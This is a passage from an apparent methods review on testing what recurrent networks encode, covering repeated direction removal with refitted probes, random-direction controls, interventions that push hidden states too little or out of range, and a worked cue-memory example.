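The same method showed what the two-dimensional plot omitted. Four components were enough to track location, but performance was impaired. Full performance required 15 components, or more than 35 when test speeds differed from those in training. Fixing the higher components barely affected how well location could be decoded, but fixing some of them, such as the sixth, ruined the behaviour.

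### When removal removes too little

Removing one direction often leaves the label in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a network stores a label y twice in its hidden state, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read the label perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if its later layers read the first copy and stays the same if they read the second, but neither result shows whether the network needs the label.

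Jiang trained several kinds of network, including LSTMs and GRUs with four layers of 128 units, on tasks such as tracking whether a binary string has an odd or even number of 1s. Removing a single direction did little harm to performance on this task, but refitted probes recovered their original accuracy. Jiang therefore removed directions repeatedly, fitting a new probe each time, until the probes fell to chance or 100 directions were gone. For comparison, Jiang also removed random sets of the same number of directions from the same layer.

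Removing 32 directions reduced the LSTM's accuracy above chance on the odd-even task by 45 per cent and the GRU's by 60 per cent, while removing random sets caused no loss. Removing 100 led to losses of 97 and 78 per cent, against at most 2 per cent for random sets. The networks evidently depended on the directions that carried the label. Some label information remained, though, since a new probe on the LSTM still scored 86 per cent on average. Jiang also altered the vectors that pass from layer to layer, so the losses show what later layers need, not what the network must carry to later time steps.

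Comparing against random directions matters most when the researcher removes a large part of the layer. On a task that required tracking the depth of nested brackets, removing 32 random directions reduced the LSTM's accuracy above chance by 28 per cent, while removing the label's directions reduced it by 57 per cent. About half of the latter drop could therefore have come from removing that many directions of any kind.

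### When a push goes too far or not far enough

Pushing the hidden state along a direction the network uses may not change the output if the push is too weak. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to remember two bits, each set by occasional pulses. Its activity settled into one of four attractors, one for each combination of bits. If a researcher pushes the state a short way from one attractor towards another, it returns and the output stays the same. The output changes only if the push carries the state across the boundary between the two.

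A push can also move the hidden state to a place it never normally reaches. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the states of a class fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of a state at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods moved hidden states outside their normal range.

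Moving a hidden state away from those the network normally produces is harmless if movement in that direction doesn't affect later computations. But an unusual state can also activate units that are inactive in normal operation. These units may produce the behaviour the researcher predicted through a mechanism the network never uses on its own.

Hawes and Nolan checked whether their intervention pushed the network's activity outside its normal range. The activity stayed within its original region, and individual units stayed within their usual range. When they instead increased all recurrent weights by 10 per cent, activity went far outside that region and the agent earned only 13 per cent of the reward. A simple version of this check compares the distance from each altered state to the nearest recorded state with the usual distance between neighbouring recorded states.

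*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves states along the curved surface on which they normally lie instead of in a straight line. If a network stores an angle on a ring, moving a state straight to the opposite side takes it through the centre, where states do not normally lie. Moving it along the ring avoids this.

### One cue-memory plot through all the tests

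Suppose a network receives cue A or B, then a delay of 60 irrelevant inputs, then a signal to report the cue. A researcher records the hidden state at the end of the delay in 200 episodes, half with each cue. A t-SNE plot of these states, coloured by cue, shows one patch of each colour.

The nearest-neighbour score is the first to check. If it is close to 100 per cent in the full latent space and far above the scores for shuffled labels, the patches in the plot reflect real neighbourhoods. A low silhouette score would then mean only that the gap between the groups is small compared with the scatter within them. If the nearest-neighbour score is about 50 per cent, the patches come from the projection or the choice of plot.

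The next test is to evaluate a probe on unseen episodes. High accuracy shows that the cue can be decoded from the hidden state. Chance accuracy shows that this kind of probe cannot decode it, but another kind might. If a classifier that receives only the last few supposedly irrelevant inputs also beats chance, those inputs reveal the cue, and the task does not test memory.

A probe's accuracy on an untrained network depends on the length of the delay. On the untrained one-unit network with a recurrent weight of 0.9 and noise of 0.02, a probe would score about 54 per cent after 60 steps, so high accuracy on the trained network would be due to training. After 30 steps, the probe would already score 98 per cent on the untrained network, so only the size of the gap between the trained and untrained scores could show an effect of training.

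In the simulation test, the ideal agent tracks the cue and whether the signal has arrived. If the maps work in both directions, the network stores what the ideal agent stores and little else. If only the map from network to ideal agent works, the network also stores something unnecessary, perhaps some of the irrelevant inputs. If it still reports correctly from the mapped states, the extra content does not affect the answer. If neither map works even though the reports are correct, the maps may be too weak or there may be too few training sequences.

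Finally, the researcher moves A states to the B side just before the signal. The network uses the cue information along that direction if it then reports B, if equally large moves in random directions don't change its reports, and if the altered states lie among normal ones. If random moves disrupt the reports just as much, the intervention has only disrupted the network's processing. If the network still reports A, the move may have been too small, the network may have used another copy of the cue, or it may not use that direction.

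Removing the cue's directions and refitting the probe helps to tell these apart, provided that removing random directions does no harm:

| | Reports fall to chance | Reports stay correct |
|---|---|---|
| **New probe fails** | The network needs the linearly readable cue | The network can answer without it, perhaps from a nonlinear code |
| **New probe succeeds** | The network needs the removed directions, but the cue survives elsewhere | The removal was incomplete, so the network may still use the cue |

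Jiang found one network in the top right cell, a Mamba model (a newer recurrent design) trained on the odd-even task. With 23 directions removed, a new probe scored 51 per cent, but the network still solved the task. The other three Mamba models, trained from different random seeds, did not all behave the same way.
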